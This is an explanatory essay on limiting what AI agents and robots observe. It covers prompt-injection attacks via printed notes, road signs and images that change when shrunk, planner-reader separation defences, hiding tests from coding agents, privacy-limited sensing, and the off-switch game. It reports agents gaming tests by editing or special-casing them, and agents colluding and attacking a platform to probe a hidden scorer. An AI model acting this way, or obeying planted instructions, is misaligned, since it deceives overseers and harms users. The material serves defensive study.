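An information bottleneck leaves the choice of what to discard to training. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, do this for policies that learn from reward, by subtracting a price for each bit of the observation that the policy uses:

adjusted reward = r − λ × [log₂ φ(z′ | s′) − log₂ m(z′ | z, a)]

Here r is the ordinary reward and λ is the penalty per bit. The policy acts on a compressed code z′ of the new observation s′, and φ is the probability of that code given the observation. A predictor m estimates the code's probability beforehand from the previous code z and action a. If the predictor gave the code a probability of 0.1 and the observation raises it to 0.8, the policy has used log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.1) = 3 bits. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 1.5. If the predictor had already given the code a probability of 0.8,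 the penalty would be zero.

A policy penalized for each bit of information it uses can reduce that penalty by ignoring detail or by keeping to situations it can predict. In a driving simulation, policies with a high penalty per bit overtook fewer cars and left more room behind the car in front. This resembles caution, but it comes from the penalty on information rather than any penalty for risk.

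Eysenbach and colleagues measured how much reward simulated walking and running robots earned when observations were deleted at random, an adversary disturbed the robot or its observations, the robot's body was made heavier, or friction was reduced. Compressed policies, which use few bits, did better than the alternatives under larger disturbances of each kind. For example, a four-legged robot disturbed by an adversary flipped over if its policy used three or more bits but stayed upright if it used fewer. However, compressed policies often earn less reward on the tasks they were trained for, which Eysenbach and colleagues think is probably unavoidable. None of the tests included a rare danger that the policy had to notice.

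Whether a bottleneck would discard information about such a danger depends more on the training data than on the penalty per bit. Suppose a child runs into the road once in 100,000 steps. Signalling this event perfectly takes only about 0.00018 bits per step on average, because there is almost never anything to report. Keeping the signal is worthwhile if noticing the child avoids a loss of more than about 18 times the penalty for one bit, and any sensible loss assigned to hitting a child would exceed that. But a policy that trains for 100,000 steps has a 37% chance of never encountering the child. In that case the information has no value during training, so any penalty above zero favors discarding it. A policy without a bottleneck would not have learned to brake for the child either, but it might have kept enough detail to react to an unfamiliar obstacle.

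Bottlenecks can also discard common information. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied the visual part of a small robot policy. When the policy used the instruction to help select 48 blocks of information from each camera view, it succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 83.2% when it received all 256. Adding a bottleneck that penalized the information in those blocks cut success on one group of tasks from 95.8% to 33.0%. In those tasks the scene alone doesn't reveal the goal, so the policy needs the instruction to select the details that matter, and the bottleneck suppressed that selection. Developers are still working on bottlenecks. *IronMan* (2026) uses one to keep irrelevant visual detail from a robot policy, and *StableVLA* (2026) uses one to filter out visual noise.

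### Removal compared with more varied data

Varied training data can break a misleading correlation without removing any of the policy's inputs. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 30 demonstrations at each of several table heights between 75 and 84 cm. At 72 and 90 cm, both outside that range, the policy succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 98% after they removed the position readings. This shows that removing the readings works better at heights the demonstrations don't cover, but not that demonstrations covering those heights would have failed.

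The kind of variety in the data matters more than the amount. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes shortcuts to robot datasets made up of parts that each have little variety and differ greatly from one another. Suppose one laboratory films only cup-lifting, from the left, and another films only drawer-opening, from the right. The policy can then identify the task from the camera angle and ignore its instructions. Doubling both collections would not help, but adding a modest number of cup-lifting recordings filmed from the right would break the link between angle and task. In the brake-light example, it would help to add recordings in which someone had disconnected the light or switched it on at random.

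Removing an input is the better choice when a designer can be confident that it is irrelevant in every situation the machine will face, as with the brake light. Few inputs meet that condition. Past frames that are misleading in one task can be essential in another, and a robot could use the position readings that worsened Zhao and colleagues' policies to detect that its arm is about to hit its own base. A designer who hides such an input from the policy can still pass it to a separate safety system. For example, a robot could pick up the spoon using an edited image while a collision monitor used the unedited one.

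## Blocking attacks by narrowing what an agent reads and sees

Misleading inputs can make a learned policy fail, whether they arise by accident or come from an attacker. Attacks are easiest when a language model controls the agent. The model receives the user's request, the web page the agent is reading and the words on a sign in its camera image together, and nothing reliably marks which are instructions and which are only information. Planting instructions in such an input is called prompt injection. Anyone who can email the user, post a product review, name a file or put up a poster can try it, and if the attack works, the agent follows the planted instructions with its user's permissions.

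Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions or add a detector for them. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) regard both as heuristics that make attacks harder but guarantee nothing. An observation limit can provide a guarantee, because if the planted text never reaches the component that chooses the agent's actions, the mutual information between that text and the choice is zero, however persuasive the text is.

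### Printed notes that redirect robots

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a robot's table with three coloured baskets and a printed note. In 5,670 trials, they asked three vision-language models to plan where to put a piece of fruit. A note wishing the reader a nice day never caused the errors they were looking for. Across 20 notes that gave other directions, Qwen3-VL-32B followed the note in 5.0% of trials, compared with 27.0% for GPT-4o and 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Notes written as messages from the system, its operator or a safety authority worked best, while plain labels never worked. Stating the sorting rule in the user's command made Qwen3-VL-32B and GPT-4o more vulnerable, apparently because there was then a rule that a note could rewrite.

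The models' written reasoning mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks. GPT-4o mentioned it in 35.1% of all trials and complied in 76.7% of those, so its overall compliance rate was 27%. A defence can therefore reduce how often the model reads the note or how often it complies. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
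| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Asking the model again whether the plan fits the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Masking all text in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only masking limits what the model observes, and only it stopped every attack on all three models. Masking did not interfere with sorting fruit, but it would also prevent a robot from reading a medicine label or a shelf number. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) proposes a more selective edit, which replaces only the text likely to affect the current question. It reports a recovery rate of 67.9–75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5–1.1%, so the edit rarely spoils a good answer but leaves at least a quarter of the attacks' damage unrepaired.

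Masking is harder to justify outdoors. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed signs to mislead models that land drones, drive cars and track vehicles from the air. On images not used to design the signs, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer 71–91% of the time, compared with 0–2% without a sign. In a test with a second vehicle directly in front of a small robot car, GPT-4o told the car to go forward in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with one beside the route. In one case GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the car might crash, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

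Burbano and colleagues argue that switching off text reading works only in narrow settings, because a car on a public road may have to follow a road worker's handheld sign. Accepting instructions only from authenticated people has the same drawback, since a household can list who may give its robot orders, but nobody can make such a list for a city street.

Lowering the resolution is a weaker defence than masking. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) drove a camera-equipped vehicle past printed text and counted an attack as successful if the model's output contained the attacker's word. The success rate was at least 80% for each of the six models. For GPT-4o, it fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five, and from 93% in clear images to 30% in blurred ones. But a vehicle driving towards a sign soon gets close enough to read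 it. Halving a camera's resolution halves the distance at which it can resolve a given sign, but an attacker can restore that distance by doubling the height of the letters. All these experiments used models older than the best of late 2026, which may be harder to fool.

### Separating the planner from the content

Software agents often have to read untrusted text to do their job, so it can't all be masked. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, in which one language model plans and a second reads the untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this into a system called CaMeL in 2025. In CaMeL, the planning model writes a complete program before the agent reads anything. A custom interpreter then runs the program and enforces rules on how data may be used, as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes.

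Suppose a user tells an email assistant to pay the invoice that the caterer sent on Monday.

1. The planning model receives the request and a list of tools. It writes a program that finds the email, extracts the amount and the account number, makes the payment and tells the user.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it under a name such as EMAIL. The planner can refer to EMAIL but never sees its contents.
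3. The second model reads the email. It has no tools, and its answer must consist of an amount and an account number in a fixed format.
4. The software stores both values with tags recording that they came from an email, then checks them against a policy.
5. If the check succeeds, the software puts the values into the payment command and runs it.

Suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The second model may try to comply, but it cannot send email, and the program has no step that forwards anything. An attacker cannot add such a step by changing the email's text.

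If the attacker instead changes the account number on the invoice, the program runs as planned and pays the attacker, unless the policy check stops it. Separation protects the choice of actions but not the values they use. *Trident* (2026), which uses a similar caterer's invoice as an example, closes most of this gap by taking the account number from the company's own record of the vendor. The email can then influence only which vendor on file gets paid and how much, up to $5,000.

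The second model can also leak information through its answers. If the program gives it a stranger's email and the user's calendar so it can draft a reply, an instruction planted in the email can cause private appointments to appear in the draft. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models this by letting the attacker choose how the answer depends on everything the second model receives. The program should give that model as little private data as possible, and the software should track where its answers go.

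Dongol also analyses a simpler protection, which limits actions instead of observations. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, it permanently loses every tool that planted text could misuse. Computer-checked proofs show that this prevents additional leaks if each planted instruction triggers a single action and the model's decision to obey does not depend on the secrets. Removing the tools even one step later leaves a gap in the protection. However, an agent that has read an email can no longer answer it, whereas an agent with a separate planner can.

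### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compares undefended agents with separated ones on three benchmarks. The first, AgentDojo, has office, messaging, travel and banking tasks with instructions planted in the data. In the second, an agent repairs software from bug reports that contain planted instructions. The third covers customer-management and finance tasks and is not in the table below. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests Baya, a web agent that writes its whole program before it visits a site. The paper measures completed tasks and successful attacks on separate benchmarks.

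| Benchmark | Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Separated, no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Websites | Undefended, browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% |
| | Undefended, browser and site functions | 66.7% | 16.2% |
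| | Baya | 77.8% | 0.0% |

In tests by Hu and colleagues, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed half as many tasks as the undefended agent. They gave it three attempts to write a working program instead of the usual ten, though its original developers reported that it completed only about 35% of tasks with ten.

Baya completed more tasks than the undefended agents, so separation doesn't have to reduce performance. But it used a documented list of each site's functions, which Chow and colleagues prepared by hand, and it took about 327 seconds per task, compared with 60 to 87 for the undefended agents. Its 0% attack success rate covers only attacks that add new actions, so it would not count a seller using a product description to persuade the agent to buy a counterfeit.

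Separation is harder when an agent operates a computer through screenshots, because the planner has to write instructions for screens it will never see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and about half of its steps were fallbacks that never ran. Of the 109 tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the separated agent solved 28% at the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. Reaching 57% in practice would require someone to tell which attempt worked.

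Figures for tasks completed under attack can make a defence look worse than it is. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the attacker's text replaces the information needed to pay the bill, so no agent could complete the task.

### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot finish

A planner that never reads the content cannot adapt its plan to it. Suppose the user says "take care of what the caterer's email asks for". The email might request a payment, a guest list or a new date, and the planner cannot write the program without that information. Letting the planner read the email would solve this, but any instructions an attacker had put in the email could then change the plan.

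Chow and colleagues divide web tasks into three groups. An ordinary program can do tasks in the first group, such as putting the best-rated headphones under $200 in a basket. Tasks in the second, such as summarising reviews, need a model to interpret text but not to choose new actions. In the third, the content determines the actions, as when a user asks an agent to complete every request in an inbox, so a fixed plan cannot do these tasks. According to an earlier analysis they cite, the benchmark on which Baya scored 77.8% contains no tasks of this third kind, so the score does not show how often a fixed plan would be enough in an ordinary office.

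A fixed plan also works poorly for debugging, because each test result determines what to try next. Data analysis suffers too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that writes database queries but never sees the results, so it cannot judge whether they answer the user's question.

No defence works for every request. According to *Trident*, if a user says only "do what Jane's email says" and an attacker has added a line to that email, no policy can always distinguish what the user intended from what the attacker wants. The user has to give more detailed instructions or approve the actions one by one, and people who approve many actions tend to stop reading them.

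### Letting a few bits through

A designer can let the planner learn a limited amount about untrusted content. In Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent, the model that reads untrusted text can send a short hint at each step to the model that acts. In software repair, hints of at most 100 characters raised completed repairs from none to 62.5%, because without them the acting model could not learn from the bug report what to repair. Across limits from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints improved performance but also made attacks more likely to succeed. On the customer-management and finance tasks, also with a 100-character limit, Twin Agent cut successful attacks from 10.0% to 3.3% with GPT-5.2 and from 26.7% to 3.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. It completed nearly as many of these tasks as the undefended agents.

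*Trident* counts the information in bits. Its planner can ask the reading model questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether the email contains an invoice. Each answer uses up part of an influence budget β. Events that an attacker can trigger, such as a failed query, use up a feedback budget σ. If the user's inputs and the models' random choices stay the same, an attacker can steer the agent into at most

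2^(β + σ)

different sequences of visible actions. With ten yes-or-no answers and no feedback, that is 1,024. A 100-character hint drawn from the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard can carry about 657 bits, so a similar count for Twin Agent would give no useful limit.

Twin Agent's security depends instead on how hard it is to persuade a strong model with a very short message, especially one that a detector has screened. Hu and colleagues tested this with an attack designed for their system. The attack always made the reading model pass on the attacker's hint, and made the acting model do harm in 4.7% of tasks. They offer no formal guarantee.

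An attack can do harm even with a small budget, because a single bit can decide whether a payment goes ahead. *Trident* therefore also requires every action to satisfy a policy written before the agent reads anything untrusted. With four models, the system completed 54–74% of tasks under attack on a benchmark built around plans that depend on content. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the actions that the policy did not cover.

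### Images that change when they shrink

Limiting what a model observes can also make an attack possible. To save computing time, many systems shrink large images before passing them to a model. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) showed that an image can look harmless at full size but display instructions once it is shrunk.

Shrinking an image combines several pixels into one, and common methods give some of those pixels much more weight than others. An attacker who knows the method can use the heavily weighted pixels to form text in the small image and the other pixels to keep the large image looking ordinary. The text appears because shrinking removes the detail that hid it, even though it adds no information.

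Trail of Bits, a security company, used such an image to make Google's Gemini command-line tool send a user's calendar data to an outside email address. The tool did not ask the user first because it was set to approve every action automatically. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and other products. Vertex AI Studio, one of these products, showed the user the full-size image while the model received the small one, so the user would have seen nothing wrong.

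The person and the model should see the same image. Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or to show the user the shrunken version if they must. It also recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. Text needs similar care because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, an attack can hide private data in an outgoing email as non-printing characters, which a person approving the email would miss.

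Lower resolution made the printed signs in Ling and colleagues' tests less effective, but it makes this attack possible. This is probably because an attacker who supplies a digital file can set every pixel, while one who puts up a poster cannot set individual pixels in a moving camera's image.

### Extra inputs as routes and as checks

Each new type of input gives an attacker another place to put instructions. A vision system that only classifies objects cannot follow written instructions, but replacing it with a model that can read makes the agent vulnerable to them. Adding a microphone exposes the agent to spoken instructions as well. Samarakoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions hidden in images and sound got past defences that screened only text.

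A second input can also expose an attack if the attacker doesn't control both. Foerster and colleagues tested this on their computer-using agent. Its planner was safe from planted instructions, but an advertisement made to look like a cookie notice could still trick the model reading the page into choosing a harmful branch of the plan. To catch such advertisements, they compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code. This worked when the code marked the banner as an advertisement, but failed when the attacker could write the banner's code and so controlled both inputs.

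They also had a second model check the first one's answer. The second model could not reliably distinguish false cookie notices from real ones without also blocking ordinary tasks, and small changes to an advertisement's pixels got past it. Adding this check raised the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) from 1.9 to 6.6 times what an undefended agent used.

Robots can use checks that are harder to forge, such as distance sensors. Suppose a sign fools the camera's model 90% of the time, and a distance sensor independently misses an obstacle 5% of the time. If either one can stop the robot, both fail in 4.5% of cases. Printed words don't affect a distance reading, so independence is much more plausible here than for a screenshot and code that the same advertiser supplied.

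How the designer connects the sensor also matters. In Burbano and colleagues' test, GPT-4o had already recognised that the robot car might crash but followed the sign anyway, so giving it a distance reading as well might change little. A separate brake that stops the car whenever something is too close, and that receives no text or images, would work whatever the sign said.

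## Withholding test files, answers and personal data

The limits in the previous section protect an agent from outsiders. A designer may also withhold information because the agent itself could misuse it. A coding agent that can read the tests for its work can write code that passes them without doing the job. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting how the scoring works. An assistant with access to a user's whole mailbox can reveal information unrelated to its task.

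### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is often hard to tell whether a program passed its tests honestly. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues made the tests contradict the written specification, so any pass involves cheating. They started from 103 programming puzzles and 349 repairs to real software, and had a language model alter the tests in two ways. A one-off change gives a single test the wrong expected answer. For example, the right count of certain numbers between 10 and 20 in one puzzle is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A conflicting change keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it. For the software repairs, they discarded any altered tests that the known correct repair still passed.

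The agents could read and edit the tests and submit several times, with feedback after each failure. They were told not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting repairs and o3 on 49%. Cheating was rarer on the puzzles, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of those with one-off changes.

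| Way of cheating | Example | Stopped by read-only tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a test | Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the condition that a test checked | Yes |
| Special-casing, or writing code for one test's exact input | GPT-4.1 returned a fixed answer when a test asked for a particular item | No |
| Rigging comparisons | GPT-5 made an error code that counted as equal to any text | No |
| Keeping count | Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave a different answer the second time a test asked the same question | No |

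Zhong and colleagues then varied access to the tests on the software repairs. When they hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and made edits useless. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, because Claude models cheated mainly by editing tests. It helped less with GPT-5 and o3, which used all four cheating methods, because read-only access blocks only one of them. Hiding the tests removes the information that all four rely on. Most of the few remaining passes with hidden tests came from code general enough to handle unexpected tests.

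Part of the loss in honest performance may come from badly written tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a repair task whose tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so many valid repairs fail because they use a different name. An agent that can read the tests can copy the name. A designer could put the name in the task description and still hide the expected answers. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) recommends instructions complete enough that an agent that follows them will pass.

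Feedback can also reveal what a designer has hidden. A "pass" or "fail" gives the agent at most one bit of information per submission, but an error message that includes the expected answer reveals the test. When agents could read the tests, allowing several submissions raised average honest success from 80% to 83% and cheating from 33% to 38%.

### Forbidding and recording

A designer can also leave the tests readable and tell the agent not to misuse them. Zhong and colleagues tried a strict prompt that told the agent to stop if a test was wrong and not to shape its code around the tests. On the puzzles with conflicting tests, this prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. On the repair tasks with conflicting tests, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

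*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested how specific a prohibition has to be to work. The researchers added a folder to each of 89 command-line tasks, containing the reference solution and the tests, with a note stating the folder's purpose. Software recorded whenever an agent opened those files, and the table gives the share of runs in which this happened.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended shortcuts" | "Do not open solution or test files" | "Do not read this folder" |
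|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

(The headings paraphrase the prompts.)

Specific prohibitions almost eliminated the behaviour in four of the five models. But Roth and colleagues consider the general warning more realistic, because designers seldom know in advance which shortcut an agent will find. An agent can interpret a specific prohibition too literally. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could run the forbidden files as long as it didn't read them. Opening a file isn't always deceptive. Claude Opus 5 told the user in one run that it had read the tests, and offered to redo the work without them.

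Prohibitions work less well when the shortcut is in data that the agent needs. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents prediction tasks with a public test set and a hidden one. In one task, the training data and the public test set shared sources, such as users or devices, so an agent could look up a source's earlier values instead of learning a rule that worked for new sources. Across three tasks and seven agents, forbidding such shortcuts reduced cheating only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment made no difference.

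Some of these cases are debatable, because without the rule the agents' only goal was to raise the public score. Hiding the label that identifies each source would not remove the shortcut, since rows from the same source have nearly identical features. The designer would have to split the data so that each source appears on only one side of the split.

Another option is to tell an agent that someone is watching. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 60 of the puzzles with one-off changes and added one sentence to its instructions.

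| Added sentence | Tasks on which it cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 of 60 |

(The sentences are shortened.)

The model did about as well on solvable puzzles in every condition, although the experiment included only 30 of these and could have missed a small loss. Ghosh, who developed the recording software, recorded the runs in all five conditions, so the reductions came from the sentences and not from the recording. In a follow-up, the agent also had a tool that its instructions falsely described as unrecorded. It cheated on 4 of 60 tasks and never used that tool to write the cheating code. The threat of detection may therefore not be the main reason the sentences worked. They may simply have served as a reminder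 of what counted as proper work.

The best direct comparison of hiding and forbidding is on the conflicting software repairs, where GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of tasks under the strict prompt but on almost none when the tests were hidden. On Ghosh's puzzles, an explicit prohibition did better than a notice of recording, but by only five tasks, and the tests stayed visible throughout. None of these studies compared hiding, forbidding and recording on the same tasks. Hiding seems the most dependable of the three because it works even if the model is unwilling to comply. A specific prohibition reduces honest performance less than hiding does, and may be enough if the designer can name the misuse.

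Cheating rates also vary too much between models and set-ups to generalize from one study to another. Roth and colleagues found that four recent models cheated on 78–100% of ImpossibleBench tasks, while Ghosh measured rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the puzzles.

### A visible scorer and a hidden one

Developers often want an agent to measure its own progress, which requires a visible score. They can give it one scorer and withhold another for the final check. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, did this with 17 models and 38 tasks. The agents could read one scorer in their workspace. The other ran in a container they could not reach and used data they had never seen.

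One task was to design a small network of comparisons that sorts 16 values. The visible scorer checked about 300 sample inputs, so a network that sorted only those could score well. The hidden scorer checked all 65,536 combinations of zeros and ones, which is enough to prove that a network sorts every possible input. In another task, the agent had to build a model's evaluation itself, and the visible scorer accepted whatever result the agent reported.

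The agents cheated without being told to in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on narrower programming tasks. Huang and colleagues traced how 51 of the cheats began. In 27, the agent had just observed something exploitable, such as readable answers or a loose scoring rule. The other 24 started from the agent's own reasoning. Hiding answers and scoring code might therefore prevent many cheats, but probably not all. The study did not test this, because every agent had the visible scorer and the hidden scorer was used only as a check.

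With a hidden check, the owner can see that a score is inflated, even if the check does nothing to stop the agent from inflating it. In BAITBENCH's classification task, accuracy was typically 25 percentage points lower on the hidden data for runs judged to be cheating, and 0.5 points lower for the rest. But the judges had seen the hidden scores, so this is not independent confirmation. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that hidden tests added little to a language model that reviewed the agents' work for cheating. The model was already very effective when the cheating was unambiguous.

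### When the scorer becomes something to look for

An agent trying to score well has a reason to find out how the scoring works, even when the scorer is hidden. An extreme case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

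According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the agents could already produce answers that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. They were trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not implemented, as far as METR could tell. Telling the agents how the scoring really worked might have removed their motive for the attack, but it would also have let them cheat on the test.

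METR inferred motive from the agents' written reasoning and messages, not from an experiment. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts, largely using AI agents that were often unreliable. Nobody has run the same tasks with the scorer disclosed to the agents to see whether they would have behaved differently.

Letting agents report that a task is impossible could reduce the pressure to search for the scorer. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person. On the conflicting repairs, this option cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a fairly small loss of honest performance, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Agents could still read the tests in this experiment, so it did not show whether the option also stops them from looking for hidden tests.

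Agents sometimes find hidden information simply by looking it up. The US standards agency NIST reviewed attempts at 498 software repairs and found two in which o3 had looked up a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. It found no such cases for the other models it tested. The coding-tool company Cursor has since described newer agents that found fixes in a project's stored history or on public websites, including one that came across a page with the hidden tests. Deleting a test file from the workspace does little if the agent can find a copy online. A designer can cut off network access, but the agent then also loses documentation it may need to do the task honestly.

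Bercovich advises benchmark designers to copy the tests into the agent's environment only when scoring begins. An audit that Bercovich cites found that agents could cheat on more than 15% of the tasks in five public benchmarks.

### Showing an agent only the personal data it needs

Hiding personal data should usually reduce performance less than hiding tests, because most of a user's data is irrelevant to the task. An assistant booking a dentist's appointment, for example, needs to know when the user is free but not that Tuesday's meeting is with a divorce lawyer. If the week has 40 one-hour slots, a list of which are free contains at most 40 bits and no names. The assistant can book a free slot just as well with this list as with the full calendar. But if the user is busy all week, it cannot judge which meeting to move and has to ask.

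*AirGapAgent* (2024) was an early proposal to apply this principle to language models. One model selects the data that the task requires, and a separate model that receives only this selection talks to outside parties. An outsider can't manipulate the second model into revealing data it never received. In the paper's tests, an ordinary agent using Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private data, but a single manipulative message reduced this to 45%. The separated agent protected 97% under the same attack. The method depends on the first model choosing the right data at the start, and a conversation can later need something that was left out.

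Agents may also disclose too much when nobody is attacking them. *AgentDAM* (2025) tested web agents on realistic tasks whose background material included private details that the tasks did not require. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models sometimes used these details, though instructions about privacy reduced the leaks. Unlike AirGapAgent, which controls what data agents receive, the benchmark measures how agents use data they already have.

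A prohibition may work better for data that does not help the agent with its task. In 40 of Ghosh's runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had access to a planted fake credential but was instructed not to read it, and it never tried to. The credential could not help it solve the puzzle, whereas the solution files that models opened in Roth and colleagues' tests were much more useful for their tasks. Even when an agent leaves such data alone by default, withholding the data still protects against prompt injection.

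### Cameras that show less of a home

A home robot's camera records a scene before the robot can select the relevant facts, so the designer has to limit the sensor. *Privacy-Preserving Human Activity Recognition from Extreme Low Resolution* (2017) proposed recognising people's activities from images of 16 by 12 pixels, which have 1/1,600 as many pixels as a 640-by-480 image. To compensate for the lost detail, the method makes many different low-resolution copies of each sharp training video. This improves recognition, but accuracy on large collections of varied actions remains well below what sharp video allows.

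The camera model used earlier for detecting pedestrians shows what such an image can hide. Suppose the 640-by-480 camera has a focal length of 500 pixels and a person 1.7 m tall stands 3 m away. The person is about 283 pixels tall in the full image and 7 in the small one. A face 20 cm high shrinks from 33 pixels to less than one. The robot could probably tell whether the person is standing or lying on the floor, but it couldn't recognise the face, find a dropped pill or read a medicine label. The protection weakens as the robot comes closer, and at half a metre the face is 5 pixels high in the small image.

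Hiding a face does not always hide a person's identity. Identifying one person among a million takes about 20 bits of information, but identifying one of four equally likely household members takes only two, which height, gait or a habit of sitting in the same chair could provide. Very low resolution therefore conceals a person better from a stranger who obtains the images than from someone who knows the household.

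A depth-only camera records the distance to each surface instead of its colour. Its images show the shapes a robot needs to avoid furniture or detect a fall, but not writing or the contents of computer screens. However, they also show body shape, and some phones recognise their owner from a detailed depth map of the face. A designer who wants to hide identity may therefore have to reduce the resolution of a depth camera too.

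If a robot takes a sharp picture and then lowers its resolution, someone who gains control of its software may be able to steal the original. A sensor that can only produce coarse images avoids this risk, but the robot then can't see fine detail even when its owner wants it to. A household could instead combine a coarse sensor that is always on with a sharp camera behind a shutter that a person opens by hand.

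## How information changes an agent's deference to people

Hiding a test file or a calendar from an agent stops the agent from misusing it. What an agent knows can also affect whether it lets people correct it. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Researchers have used game theory to study when an agent would still let a person switch it off, and how that depends on what each of them knows.

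### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose only goal is to get the person the best outcome, but which is unsure what the person wants. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, who knows U. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either permit it or switch the robot off.

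Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, the person permits the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the other two choices if the person always chooses correctly, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot free information about U, so the proof resembles the standard proof that information never hurts an ideal decision-maker.

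The result is weaker if people make mistakes. If the person in this example makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which beats acting only when e is below one third. If the robot then learns more about the person and becomes 98% sure that the action is good, waiting beats acting only when the person errs less than about 4% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

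For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derived the general formula

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

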